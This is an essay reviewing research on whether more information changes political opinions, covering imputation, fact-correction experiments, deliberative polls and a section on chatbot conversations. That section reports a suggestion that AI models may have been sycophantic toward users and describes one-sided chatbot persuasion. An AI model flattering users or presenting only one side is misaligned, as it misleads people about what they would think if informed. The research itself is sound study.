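People who follow politics closely hear more of what their party's leaders say. A well-informed Republican may oppose a policy mainly because she knows that Republican politicians oppose it, and a well-informed Democrat may support it mainly because Democratic politicians do. Researchers who use imputation count both as effects of knowledge. In a sense they are, since both people have learned where their party stands and may have good reasons to trust it, but neither needs to know anything else about the policy. If these cues from party leaders explain much of the information effect, raising everyone's knowledge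 score should push the parties apart, and much of the movement should cancel out across the public.

How much people rely on party cues seems to depend on circumstances. Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013), in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, found that when parties are polarized, their endorsements influence opinion more and substantive information influences it less. The effect of information measured when party conflict is mild may therefore be a poor guide to its effect when parties are more polarized. However, Bullock (2011), in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, presents two experiments as evidence against the view that citizens follow their party's elites so closely that they ignore other information about a policy.

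A related objection is that knowledge makes people dogmatic. The political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge gave people a 17-item knowledge test and argued that those who know more are better at arguing against facts they dislike, because they have more information to use in counterarguments. The philosopher Michael Hannon suggests instead that strong partisanship leads people both to learn about politics and to reason in a biased way.

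These two explanations have different consequences for imputation. If Taber and Lodge are right, a low scorer who learned more would become more dogmatic, and the model may correctly predict her opinion even if we don't admire how she reached it. If Hannon is right, partisanship is a confounder, and the model assigns the opinions of committed partisans to people with weak party loyalties, who might not adopt those opinions if they learned more facts.

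Ahlstrom-Vij accepts Taber and Lodge's version for the sake of argument. He replies that some dogmatism is useful in politics because it protects people who already know a lot from the many falsehoods they encounter. This reply defends the quality of informed people's opinions but doesn't help to show that knowledge caused them.

### Caplan's caution

The economist Bryan Caplan supports using imputation in politics, but in *Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach* he is wary of applying it to what people buy. For example, a researcher could test people's knowledge of financial markets and estimate how everyone would invest if they knew more. Caplan strongly suspects that many more people would choose index funds.

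One of Caplan's worries is that preferences can cause knowledge. People who know a lot about reptiles buy more reptiles, but probably because they liked reptiles first and then read about them. Teaching everyone about reptiles wouldn't create many new reptile owners. Caplan thinks this matters less in politics, because people rarely study international trade just for fun. The best counterexample he can think of is that people who know a lot about politics may support public television because they enjoy its programmes.

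Some evidence supports his view. In *Does Issue Importance Predict Learning about Candidates?*, Robison used repeated interviews with the same Americans in 2008 and 2009 and found little sign that caring about an issue led people to learn more about the candidates. However, these interviews cover only one election. A lifelong commitment to a cause could still shape what someone knows by age fifty.

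Caplan also worries that the average effect of learning more may not hold for every individual. A government policy applies to everyone, so for political purposes it may be enough to know how the distribution of opinion would change. But consumers each buy something different, so even if learning more would change what the average person buys, many people might not change, and some might move in the opposite direction. Caplan suggests that the "error term", the part of people's answers that the model can't explain, may consist of person-specific preferences.

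This second worry also applies to politics if the aim is to find a particular person's informed preference. Suppose 60% of well-informed people who share a certain woman's background favour a policy. Imputation gives her a 60% probability of favouring it, but she may belong firmly to the other 40%, for reasons no survey recorded.

### Following the same people

Researchers can interview the same people several times and compare changes in their knowledge with changes in their opinions. Traits that stay the same throughout, such as upbringing, can't explain why someone's opinion changed. Researchers can also match each person who learned more with someone who started out very similar but didn't, then compare what the two think afterwards.

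In *Rethinking the Role of Political Information* (*Public Opinion Quarterly*, 2011), the political scientist Matthew Levendusky argued that studies comparing different people at a single time systematically overstate the effects of information. When he used several techniques to reduce this bias, the estimated effects often fell to between a quarter and a half of their former size. *What People Know isn't as Important as We Thought* (2011), a blog post about the article, quotes his conclusion that this leaves room for other factors and other kinds of information to matter to voters.

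Levendusky studied political behaviour, including voting and participation, so his results don't directly show how much to shrink estimates for opinions on policy. If the same correction applied, Althaus's average individual shift of 12.8 points would fall to about 3 to 6 points, and his collective shift of 6.5 points to about 1.5 to 3.

In *The Varying Role of Voter Information Across Democratic Societies*, Sekhon used matching on surveys that followed voters through election campaigns. To estimate how a voter would have voted if she had been better informed, he looked for someone who was comparable to her at the start of the campaign but then became better informed.

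In the United States, voters who had become better informed had different voting intentions in September from the similar voters they were matched with, but by election day in November there was no significant difference. Sekhon thinks the campaign gave poorly informed voters the cues they needed. In the Mexican election of 2000, the difference remained on election day, and he suggests that newer democracies lack the well-developed parties and interest groups that supply such cues. The results were much the same whether he measured knowledge with interviewers' ratings, factual questions or questions about the campaign itself.

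The American result contradicts Bartels's finding that shortcuts don't make uninformed people vote as they would if they were informed. But it covers only what people learn during one campaign. The long-term habits of thought that Althaus considers part of being informed would hardly develop in that time. Matching also makes people alike only in the traits that the survey recorded. And Sekhon doesn't claim that American voters choose as they would with perfect information, since the well informed and the poorly informed may make the same mistakes.

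Studies of change can also make the effect of knowledge look too small, because test scores are noisy. Sekhon reports that most knowledge scales in American election surveys have a reliability of about 0.8 to 0.85. A reliability of 0.8 means that 80% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. If people take such a test twice, and their real knowledge at the two times has a correlation of 0.9, the correlation between their scores is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The reliability of the measured change is then (0.8 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72), or about 0.29. A simple estimate of the effect of learning would therefore be about 29% of its true size, even with no confounding.

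Poor measurement may therefore explain some of the shrinkage in this kind of research. It is a less convincing explanation of Sekhon's American result, because he did find differences in September.

Sekhon also distinguishes how Jane would vote if she knew more from who would win if everyone did. In a fully informed country, candidates, parties and the media would all behave differently, and he knows of no way to estimate the result from data. Ahlstrom-Vij notes a similar limit in studies of imputed votes, which take the parties on the ballot as given, although informed voters might have led those parties to change their policies. Imputation estimates how each person's views would differ if that person knew more and nothing else changed.

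### Two methods with the same respondents

Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, estimated informed opinion for a single sample in two ways, by imputation and from a deliberative poll. His doctoral thesis, *Political attitudes* (2002), had already combined deliberative-poll data with regression modelling to better estimate the causal effect of information. The data came from a British poll on political issues.

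Under both methods, political knowledge strongly affected individual preferences across a range of prominent policy areas. Most of these effects cancelled out, so collective opinion usually changed only modestly, but it shifted substantially on a significant minority of issues. The two methods' estimates were broadly similar to each other and to those of earlier studies.

The similarity between imputed shifts and those seen in deliberative polls is probably the best evidence that imputed shifts aren't just the result of confounding, because the two methods have different weaknesses. Participants in a deliberative poll don't change their personality or upbringing over a weekend, so those traits can't explain a change in their average opinion. Other people might influence them during the weekend, but that can't affect an imputation from their earlier answers. If the imputed shifts reflected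 only stable differences between people, we would have little reason to expect similar shifts when those people learned and talked about the issues.

Broad similarity is a fairly loose standard, because two methods could each give an average shift of 5 points and still shift opinion in opposite directions on many questions. Sturgis claims only "some" support for the two approaches.

His results are also easier to reconcile with Levendusky's and Sekhon's than they may appear. Knowing which candidate belongs to her party can often lead a voter to the same choice she would make if she knew more, and campaigns repeatedly give her that information. Nobody runs a comparable campaign about most policy questions, so ignorance may well affect policy opinions more than votes.

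Sturgis, Cooper and Fife-Schaw (2005), in *Attitudes to biotechnology*, applied imputation to attitudes to gene therapy, the use of genetic data and genetic research in general. They were testing the "deficit model", the idea that people are wary of science because they don't know enough about it. Their data came from a British social survey from 2000 and a consultative panel on gene therapy from 1999. They measured general scientific knowledge and knowledge of modern genetics separately.

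Knowledge appeared to affect people's views, but its effect varied with the application and the person's social position. This is some evidence against the simplest kind of confounding. If well-informed people differed from others only in trusting scientists more, we would expect them to be more favourable to every application. A more complicated set of omitted traits could still produce the pattern. Even if the effects are real, learning might change someone's view of genetic data differently from their view of gene therapy.

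## What happens when people are given specific facts?

Researchers who tell a fact to randomly chosen people avoid most of the problems of comparing well-informed people with everyone else. But each experiment measures only the effect of the fact it uses, and some facts change people's views a good deal while others that seem just as relevant have almost no effect.

### Crime and foreign aid

Gilens's experiments, on subjects including crime and foreign aid, indicated that policy-specific facts matter more than many analysts had expected.

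When Gilens told people with good general knowledge of politics that crime had fallen, their support for building prisons dropped by about 19 percentage points. General knowledge alone was associated with about 12 points more support. An imputation based on general knowledge would therefore suggest that a better-informed public would want more prisons, even though well-informed people wanted fewer after learning a directly relevant fact. Taken at face value, the two estimates imply that gaining both the general knowledge and the fact about crime would lower a person's support by about 7 points. But both estimates have wide standard errors, so even the direction of this combined effect is uncertain.

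The facts made the most difference to people who already knew a lot about politics. One might have expected the reverse, since these people have more existing information to outweigh anything new. Gilens suggests that general knowledge, and the mental abilities that go with it, help people use a new fact when forming judgements. If so, we can't find the effect of knowing many things by adding up the effects of learning each one separately, because a fact that doesn't change the views of someone who knows little about politics might change them if she knew more.

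Facts about foreign aid also affected opinion in Gilens's study, which, unlike KFF's later poll, had a randomly assigned comparison group. However, the effect of hearing a fact faded even within a single interview.

### Welfare

Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues (2000), in *Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship*, found that people responded much less to facts about welfare, the American system of payments to poor families. In a telephone survey of Illinois residents, interviewers read six facts to about 300 randomly chosen people and asked whether they had heard each one. They were told, for example, that 7% of families were on welfare, that the average family on welfare received about $6,000 a year, and that welfare took 1% of the federal budget. A second group took a multiple-choice quiz on the same facts, and a third group got neither.

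In the quiz, 90% of people got welfare's share of the budget wrong, and only 3% got more than half of the six answers right. Most errors overstated how big or generous welfare was. People were often most confident when they were furthest from the truth. Of those who thought a quarter of families were on welfare, 74% felt very or fairly confident, compared with 47% of those who chose the correct figure.

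People who heard the true figures about welfare had much the same views on welfare policy as those who heard nothing. The correlation of 0.42 between people's beliefs about welfare and their policy views had given some reason to think the figures would increase support, but the estimated effect was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.08. A similar experiment on health care gave the same result.

Kuklinski and colleagues think people resisted the facts because they were misinformed, meaning confident of something false, rather than merely uninformed. Another, simpler reason may be that the six facts partly cancelled each other out. People had underestimated how many mothers stayed on welfare for more than eight years, so the true figure should have made welfare look worse.

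In a second, much smaller study focused on welfare's share of the national budget, the researchers asked 66 students at Iowa State University to estimate that share and say what it should be. Immediately afterwards, they told about half of the students the true figure. Most of the students wanted a share that was lower than their estimate but higher than the true figure, much as Americans do with foreign aid. Those of them who were told the true figure therefore learned that the government was already spending less than they wanted.

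Among students who didn't hear the true figure, the gap between estimated and preferred spending strongly predicted their views. On a nine-point scale, students with a gap of 20 points were about four points more in favour of cuts than those with a gap of one point. Among students who heard the figure, the gap didn't predict their views, and overall they supported welfare spending more than the other students did. Kuklinski and colleagues conclude that facts can change opinions if they hit people "between the eyes".

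They present this as suggestive, which seems right for such a small student sample. The study may also exaggerate the effect of the fact, because the comparison group had just given two numbers that made welfare spending look excessive. Being asked for those numbers could have made them more supportive of cuts than they would otherwise have been.

### Immigration

Americans overestimate the number of immigrants in the country, and those who overestimate it more tend to have less favourable views of immigration. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) tested whether the overestimates cause the unfavourable views. In seven survey experiments over 11 years, the researchers gave some respondents accurate figures for the immigrant population. In some versions, people had to guess first, so the true figure was an explicit correction of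 their guess.

In one experiment, described by Sides in an article for Good Authority, average estimates of the immigrant share fell by 6 points among people who read the true figure and by 11 points among those whose guesses were explicitly corrected. But their attitudes to immigration did not consistently change.

A working version of the paper, Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2016), gives details of four of the national surveys. Respondents rated whether legal immigration should be increased or decreased, from 1 ("increased a lot") to 5 ("decreased a lot"). The table compares people who received the true figure with people who only guessed. A positive number means the true figure made people want less immigration.

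| Survey | Effect of the true figure | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2006, guess then correction | +0.24 | 0.12 |
| 2008, figure alone | −0.29 | 0.14 |
| 2010, first survey, figure alone | +0.23 | 0.11 |
| 2010, second survey, figure alone | +0.04 | 0.10 |
| Both 2010 surveys combined | +0.10 | 0.07 |

Taken alone, the 2008 result would suggest that the fact made people more open to immigration, while the 2006 result would suggest that it caused a backlash. The researchers suspected that open correction might have caused the backlash, so they tested both versions in 2010 but found no clear pattern. The changes of direction are also a reason to be careful with Gilens's 19-point figure, which is an imprecise estimate for one part of his sample.

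The combined estimate for 2010 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.24, so if learning the true figure makes people more favourable to immigration at all, the effect is probably very small. People who had overestimated the most did not respond differently from the rest, and telling people the immigrant share in their own ZIP code made no discernible difference either.

Hopkins and colleagues suggest that high estimates may result from people's attitudes rather than cause them. Someone who dislikes immigration and has no idea how many immigrants there are may guess a high number because it seems to fit her attitude. Her attitude doesn't depend on the number, so learning the true number doesn't change it. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asked for box A because he thought the diamond was in it. If he had wanted box A for its colour, and guessed that it held the diamond only when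 someone asked him, learning that the diamond was in box B would give him no reason to switch.

An ordinary survey can't distinguish these two kinds of belief. People with accurate estimates view immigration more favourably, so a researcher who used survey data to simulate a public with accurate estimates would predict more favourable views. The experiments suggest this prediction would be wrong.

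### Crime again

The largest set of experiments was also about crime. *The Stability of Criminal Justice Policy Views* (Esberg, Mummolo and Westwood, 2020) reports six experiments with more than 11,000 people. In the first three, the researchers told some respondents that the American homicide rate had fallen from 5.5 per 100,000 people in 2000 to 4.9 in 2015, and gave the rest a short report about a European football match.

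In the second and third experiments, only about a fifth of the comparison group, which wasn't given the statistic, knew that the rate had fallen. Offering some people 25 cents for a correct answer raised accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, which suggests that most wrong answers were sincere. The statistic raised the share of correct answers by between 42 and 55 points, so people were quite willing to accept it. But it had almost no effect on their views about the death penalty, mandatory minimum sentences, trying juveniles as adults or letting felons vote.

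People could change their views in opposite directions, leaving no net change. One person may hear that homicide is down and decide harsh sentences are no longer necessary, while another decides they are working. The fifth experiment gives some evidence on this because it asked people about mandatory minimum sentences before and after and counted changes in either direction. People who received only the statistic were 3.6 percentage points more likely to change their answer than people who received nothing, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 9.8. The statistic therefore probably changed few people's answers in either direction, though the interval is too wide to rule out a moderate number.

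These results contradict Gilens less directly than they seem to. The first three experiments did not include a question about prison spending, where Gilens found his effect. The fourth did, and Esberg and colleagues found no significant effect after allowing for the number of tests they ran. But its 1,098 respondents were divided into five groups of roughly 220, so the experiment could easily have missed a shift confined to the well informed.

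Together, the studies make it unlikely that punitive views in general depend on a belief that crime is rising. Most people who hold that belief give it up when they see the statistics but keep their views on punishment.

Esberg and colleagues also tested other ways to change opinions. A statement from a popular senator of the respondent's own party had no effect. About 6% of respondents changed their view of mandatory minimum sentences when they received the statistic and were also told, falsely, that most people of their race, gender and party disagreed with them. About 14% did so after writing an argument for the side they opposed, and adding the statistic made little difference. Even these changes mostly didn't spread to other questions about criminal justice.

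### Which facts change opinions?

How much a fact changes someone's view depends on how far it changes their belief and how much the view depends on that belief. Some studies find no effect because there was little to correct. Lawrence and Sides (2014), as described by Esberg and colleagues, gave people correct statistics on race, income, education, unemployment and poverty in the United States and found no effect on attitudes to affirmative action or aid to the poor. Sides noted in Washington Monthly that Americans already estimate average income, the unemployment rate and the share of people with college degrees fairly accurately. People therefore learn little from the correct figures on these items.

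This explanation doesn't work for immigration or homicide, where beliefs changed substantially. In those cases the view must depend very little on the belief.

Esberg and colleagues noticed that facts that change people's views are usually about the policy itself, such as what it costs or whom it affects, rather than the social conditions it is meant to improve. For example, learning how much schools spend and what teachers earn changes support for spending on schools and teachers. Learning who benefits from the estate tax, a tax on inheritances, changes support for that tax. Facts about wrongful imprisonment reduce support for capital punishment but don't increase support for broader police reform.

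This may be because a fact about a policy leaves less for the listener to work out. If someone thinks a tax falls on ordinary families and learns that it falls on a few rich ones, the conclusion is obvious. Someone who learns the homicide rate needs some view of what causes crime, whether sentences affect it and what punishment is for before they can use it to judge mandatory minimum sentences. Gilens's finding about well-informed people fits this explanation, since they are better able to fill in the missing steps.

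People also differ in how well they can use numbers, so the same statistic may affect two people quite differently. *Numeracy and the Persuasive Effect of Policy Information and Party Cues* (Mérola and Hitt, 2015) found that party cues strongly affected how people with poor numeracy responded to numerical arguments.

The distinction between policies and conditions has exceptions. Welfare's share of the budget is a fact about welfare policy, yet hearing it among six facts in an Illinois telephone interview made no detectable difference. The Iowa students responded to it after stating what share they wanted. This suggests that people often need help to see why a number matters to them, although a study of 66 students can't establish this.

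Studies of facts about immigrants and immigration policy show a similar contrast. In *Informing Voters About Immigration Policy Fosters Pro-immigration Views*, Kustov and Landgrave (2023) told a national sample how hard it is to immigrate legally to the United States, and support for more open policies rose. N-IUSSP's *Does information change attitudes toward immigrants?* describes promising results from a 2020 paper by Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal, unlike those of earlier work that corrected only people's beliefs about the size of the immigrant population. Good Authority mentions an experiment in which a broader set of facts, including immigrants' economic progress and command of English, increased support for immigration.

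However, one fact about immigrants' characteristics may not be enough to change people's views on immigration. In *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026) corrected beliefs about how much Mexican immigrants use welfare, and found only a muted effect on attitudes. A person who accepts the new figure can still give a different reason for the same view.

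People who fall back on another reason when one is corrected aren't always biased. Suppose someone opposes immigration because she believes that immigrants claim a lot of welfare, lower wages and don't learn English, and she considers any one of these reason enough. If an experimenter corrects only the first belief, she should keep her view. If all three beliefs are false, three experiments that each corrected one of them would find no effect, although she would change her mind if she learned all three facts. A null result for one fact is therefore weak evidence about what she would think with much more information.

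More information doesn't always change people's views. Esberg and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Green and colleagues (2011), in which high school students followed a civics curriculum that emphasised constitutional rights. The students learned more about civil liberties but didn't become more supportive of them. A course provides much more information than a sentence in a survey, so the null results can't all be due to short treatments.

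### Mistakes about how policies work

The political scientist Emily Thorson studies false beliefs about existing policies. She first asked people to explain policies as they would to a child, then used larger surveys to measure how common their mistakes were. In Grossmann (2024), *The impact of policy misinformation*, an interview about her book *The Invented State*, she says many people wrongly think that refugees enter the United States without background checks and that welfare payments have no time limit. More than half of those she surveyed thought China owned most of the American national debt, when its share was about 10%.

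Thorson thinks people work out many of these beliefs for themselves because news reports rarely explain how existing policies work. For example, most of the United States' debt is owed inside the country. But a person who owes money on a credit card owes it to someone else, so she reasonably assumes that the country owes its debt to another country, probably China, which she has heard a lot about.

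In her experiments, Thorson gave randomly chosen people correct information about policies, and they generally became more supportive of the policies once they knew how they worked. But when she and her co-authors gave people both false claims and corrections about Kamala Harris, Joe Biden and Donald Trump during the 2020 election, attitudes to the candidates barely changed. She points out that people already have a great deal of information about Biden, so one more item makes little difference. They have much less information about Social Security or refugee admissions, so a correction has more effect.

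Thorson also thinks that false beliefs about politicians often result from dislike of them. Most people who believed Barack Obama was born abroad already disliked him. Hopkins and colleagues explain inflated estimates of the immigrant population in the same way. Beliefs about policy details can also come from political loyalties, and she expects facts to have less effect on subjects such as abortion, where people already have strong views.

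Thorson's participants remembered the corrections a month later. The American Press Institute's *Evidence-based recommendations for journalists* likewise reports that single-sentence corrections of beliefs about policy had surprisingly long-lasting effects. People interested in politics learned the most, and supporters of both parties learned about equally. But these results concern what people remember. When Grossmann asked how far the experiments would apply outside a survey, Thorson said she didn't know whether the effect on attitudes would last a month.

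### How large are the effects?

In May 2024, 3,001 American adults took part in an online experiment on affordable housing. Everyone marked eight statements as true or false. Four were about who lives in such housing and how it works, and four were about its effects on neighbourhoods, such as crime and property values. One randomly chosen group immediately received the correct answers to the first set, with explanations. Another group received them for the second set, and a comparison group received no answers.

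Support for affordable housing was 60.6% in the comparison group, 63.7% among people who learned about its residents and funding, and 66.9% among people who learned about its effects on neighbourhoods. On the four-point scale used to measure support, the two shifts were 0.08 and 0.10, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. The researchers had expected the facts to have less effect when the proposed housing was close to a person's home, but the effects were at least as large for nearby housing as for housing farther away.

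These effects are modest, but people had little to correct. They answered more than three-quarters of the statements correctly without help. The facts about neighbourhoods raised accuracy on those statements by 13 points, and support rose by about 6 points. In the homicide experiments, accuracy rose by three or four times as much, but policy views hardly changed. How badly informed people are about a subject is evidently a poor guide to how much the facts would change their views.

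The housing experiment measured opinions just after people read the explanations, when some may have felt they should sound more supportive. Its design doesn't separate the effect of this pressure from persuasion by the facts. Effects on policy opinions may also fade faster than memory of the facts. Esberg and colleagues cite earlier research by Indermaur and colleagues in which information about sentencing had little effect on attitudes, particularly over time.

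A shift of 3 to 6 points is small compared with the 24-point fall in KFF's foreign aid poll. But foreign aid is close to an ideal case for changing views with a fact, because the error is so large and widely shared, and because few policy questions depend so directly on one number.

### Conversations with chatbots

Most survey experiments give everyone the same few sentences. A large language model, the kind of artificial intelligence behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can instead respond to each person's questions and doubts. In principle, this could solve some of the problems above. Someone with three reasons for her view can raise each of them, and someone who doesn't see what a number has to do with a policy can ask.

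Several research groups have found that conversations with AI models can change people's beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) used them to reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that models can substantially shift political opinions. The researchers instructed the models to persuade, so these studies didn't test what happens when people simply talk to a chatbot about politics.

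Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, studied conversations without that instruction. They wanted to judge whether a chatbot's influence on people's views is good or bad without requiring everyone to agree on which views are right, so they compared it with the influence of deliberative polls. If conversations with a chatbot change opinions in much the same way as these polls, that is some reason to think the chatbot's influence is acceptable.

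The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Of these, 31 were about politics and covered taxes, government benefits, climate, energy and voting. The other 34 came from a poll on how chatbots should behave, for example whether they should give answers that some people find offensive. The researchers left out immigration and some other issues because the relevant information had changed since the polls.

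The 4,088 participants, all in the United States, first gave their opinions on the proposals in one of twelve topics. Each then talked to one of six models released in 2025: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic, and the rest talked about travel for comparison. The comparison is especially important for the proposals about chatbots, because just using a chatbot might change people's opinions of how it should behave. Participants who discussed their topic sent an average of 6.6 messages over about ten minutes, and then gave their opinions again.

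About 44% of them said the conversation had changed their views. On a 0–10 scale, the average person moved 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 points on the chatbot proposals. These gross changes were significantly larger than those in the travel group, though Hewitt and colleagues describe them as modest compared with research that used models to persuade people.

For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change after the conversations with the average change in the original deliberative poll. The two were positively associated for the political proposals (*p* = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (*p* = 0.01), but not significantly associated in the travel group. Proposals that had gained support in deliberative polls therefore tended to do better in the conversations too, seemingly because people discussed them.

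Opinion changes in deliberative polls and in the conversations can be positively correlated without matching. Suppose that deliberative polls moved support for three proposals by +1, 0 and −1 points, and that conversations moved it by +0.5, +0.4 and +0.3. The correlation would be perfect, even though the conversations increased support for a proposal that deliberation made less popular. The results are good evidence that the two patterns of change are related, but they don't show that a chatbot can predict a deliberative poll's result on any particular question. The true relationship may be closer than it appears, because random error in both sets of averages weakens the measured association.

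The six models had very similar effects on opinion. They differed significantly on only one of the twelve topics, US emissions targets, and that difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. Participants still liked some models much more than others. They rated DeepSeek's answers as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most of these measures. How accurate a conversation seemed apparently had little to do with how much it changed people's minds.

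Conversations with chatbots did not bring people's views closer together. In the original deliberative polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points. After the conversations, it was 0.03 points wider, which is indistinguishable from no change. The spread of opinion across all participants, measured by the standard deviation, fell by 0.13 in the deliberative polls and rose by about 0.1 after the conversations, although this rise wasn't significantly different from the travel group (*p* = 0.07).

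Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have been sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. A person from the other party is less likely to do that. The researchers didn't test this explanation. Another possibility is that the models gave people information similar to that in a deliberative poll, but not the experience of meeting political opponents.

### Persuaded or informed?

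Someone can change her view during a conversation because she learned relevant facts, or because she heard false claims, was flattered, or heard only one side. Her survey answer may be the same in each case, so a change of opinion doesn't by itself show that she is closer to her informed preference.

One-sided conversations are a problem even if every statement is true. Suppose there are ten equally important facts about a policy, five in favour and five against, and a woman knows one of each. She is undecided, and would still be undecided if she knew all ten. A chatbot that tells her the other four facts in favour increases the number she knows from two to six, but moves her away from the view she would hold with full information. Another chatbot could move her just as far the other way by telling her the other four facts against.

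Deliberative polls try to prevent this with balanced briefings and experts who disagree. The association Hewitt and colleagues found is some evidence that ordinary conversations with these six models weren't badly one-sided overall. But it concerns averages over many people. If a model tended to strengthen whatever view each person already had, movements in opposite directions would partly cancel, and the average could still look like the result of deliberation. One would expect a small increase in the spread of opinion from such a model. However, the association also held within groups of people who started with similar attitudes, which would be surprising if the models had mainly been agreeing with everyone.

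Participants' opinions of the conversation also don't show whether they became better informed. Hewitt and colleagues asked them how accurate the chatbot seemed, but people who don't know much about a tax proposal are badly placed to judge. To find out, researchers would have to check the chatbot's claims and test what participants had learned. It would also help to know whether participants kept their new view after hearing the best case against it.

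A chatbot could also influence people differently from a deliberative poll because it informed them better. It might give someone an important fact that the poll's briefing materials left out, and so move her views in the opposite direction from the poll. Hewitt and colleagues therefore advise against training models to reproduce the results of deliberative polls, and recommend investigating large differences case by case.

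## How much do opinions change in deliberative polls?

A deliberative poll takes a whole weekend, so people can learn far more from it than from a sentence in a survey or ten minutes with a chatbot. Fishkin designed it to estimate what the public would think about an issue if they had more information and thought harder. According to Salon's *Civil discourse over "civil war"* (2019), organisers had used the method more than 100 times by then.

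### The procedure

Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, describe the usual steps:

1. The organisers interview a random sample of the public about an issue, then invite the people they interviewed to an event. They usually offer money and pay expenses, so that people with no special interest in the issue will come too.
2. They send everyone who accepts a booklet that sets out the main proposals and the arguments for and against each. An advisory board with members from different sides typically checks it for balance and accuracy.
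3. At the event, they divide participants at random into small groups. A trained moderator keeps the discussion civil, encourages quiet people, restrains talkative ones and makes sure the group hears all the main arguments.
4. Each group comes up with questions for panels of experts and politicians who disagree with each other. Participants alternate between the groups and the panels.
5. At the end, participants answer the original questions again, anonymously. Nobody asks them to reach agreement or take a vote.
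6. In many polls, the organisers also survey people who didn't attend, to see whether opinion changed outside the event.

Participants often start reading and talking about the issue once they accept the invitation, so the change between the two surveys reflects a few weeks of preparation as well as the weekend. Groups in the same poll may also hear quite different things, because organisers set only general guidelines for the discussions (Bradburn 1998).

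### Manchester, 1994

*Considered Opinions*, by Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, describes the first deliberative poll, which was about crime. Interviewers questioned 869 British voters and offered them £50, a weekend in a good Manchester hotel and a chance to appear on television. The 301 who came spent about eleven hours on the issue, including five and a half in small groups, three with experts and two questioning MPs from the three main parties.

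The participants learned a lot about crime and punishment. The share who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50% to 80%. The share who knew that it had more people serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community combined rose from 20% to 58%. But their scores did not improve on general questions about politics, such as how often Britain must hold an election.

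Most of the policy questions had a five-point scale, on which 5 was the most favourable answer. The table gives the average answers to some of them.

| Proposal | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send more offenders to prison | 3.68 | 3.19 | −0.49 |
| Let courts hear that a suspect stayed silent | 3.39 | 2.96 | −0.43 |
| Give stiffer sentences | 4.18 | 3.79 | −0.39 |
| Only warn children caught burgling for the first time | 3.24 | 3.60 | +0.36 |
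| Let on-duty police carry guns | 2.67 | 2.36 | −0.31 |
| Have parents spend more time with their children | 4.37 | 4.61 | +0.24 |
| Put more police on the beat | 4.50 | 4.33 | −0.17 |
| Make prison life tougher | 3.87 | 3.88 | +0.01 |
| Use the death penalty for some crimes | 3.80 | 3.79 | −0.01 |

Average opinion changed significantly on 35 of the 52 questions, whereas chance alone would produce two or three such changes. Participants became less punitive and more protective of suspects' rights, but they had started out very punitive, and most still wanted stiffer sentences at the end. *How Malleable Are Attitudes to Crime and Punishment?* (Hough and Park, 2002) likewise found that views became less punitive on many measures but not all.

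Individual answers changed much more than the averages did. Average support for the death penalty was almost the same after the weekend, but 42% of participants gave a different answer, and 8% switched sides. On a typical question, just over half changed their answer.

The Independent, which co-sponsored the poll, reported in *New-style poll reveals people's real opinions* that support for the death penalty had gone up. This doesn't necessarily contradict the flat average, because the number of supporters can rise without changing the average if a few people move from neutral to mild support and a few strong supporters become less sure.

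Support for prison dropped in Manchester, whereas Esberg and colleagues found that a statistic about falling homicide barely changed people's views on punishment. This may be because the two facts on which Manchester participants' knowledge improved most were about the policy itself, specifically how much Britain was already punishing people. Luskin and colleagues had the impression that many participants also took in how expensive prison is, and the argument that it might not work.

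Ten months later, the organisers gave participants the same questionnaire again. Luskin and colleagues report only that the changes showed "some persistence". General political knowledge, which had not risen over the weekend, had increased significantly by then.

They regard persistence as secondary because the poll is supposed to show what people think when they are well informed, not what they think after returning to ordinary life. This is a good reply if people go back to their old views because they have forgotten what they learned. But some may remember the facts and go back anyway, for example because the arguments seem weaker at home than they did in Manchester. For those people, the opinion they gave at the end of the weekend is doubtful evidence of what they think when well informed.

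### How large are the changes?

The best-known summary of later polls is Fishkin's. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions* reports that he looked at 58 attitude indices in nine national polls and found that 72% changed significantly. Each index averages several related questions, such as all those about punishment.

A count like this gives very little information about the size of the changes, because whether a change is significant also depends on how many people took part and how much their individual changes varied. The usual test divides the average change by *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of people's changes and *n* is the number of people. A result above about 2 or below about −2 counts as significant.

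If opinions run from 0 to 1, *s* is 0.2 and 300 people take part, an average change of 0.023 is significant. This is less than a tenth of the distance between "agree" and "strongly agree" on a five-point question. With 75 people, the change would need to be twice as large. The 72% figure is good evidence that average opinion usually moves at least a little, but it would be the same if every significant change were tiny.

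To compare the sizes of changes, we can convert answers on a five-point scale to a 0-to-1 scale by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4. The largest change in the table above, −0.49, becomes −0.12. The average change across all 46 of Manchester's five-point questions, ignoring direction, is about 0.05. The five indices that Luskin and colleagues built from these questions changed by 0.03 to 0.06.

The same changes look bigger when newspapers report them as percentages. The Independent reported that the share of participants who thought prison was an effective way to cut crime fell from 57% to 38%. This appears to be the question on which the average fell by 0.12. Someone who moves from "effective" to a neutral answer is no longer counted in the percentage, but has moved only a quarter of the way along the scale.

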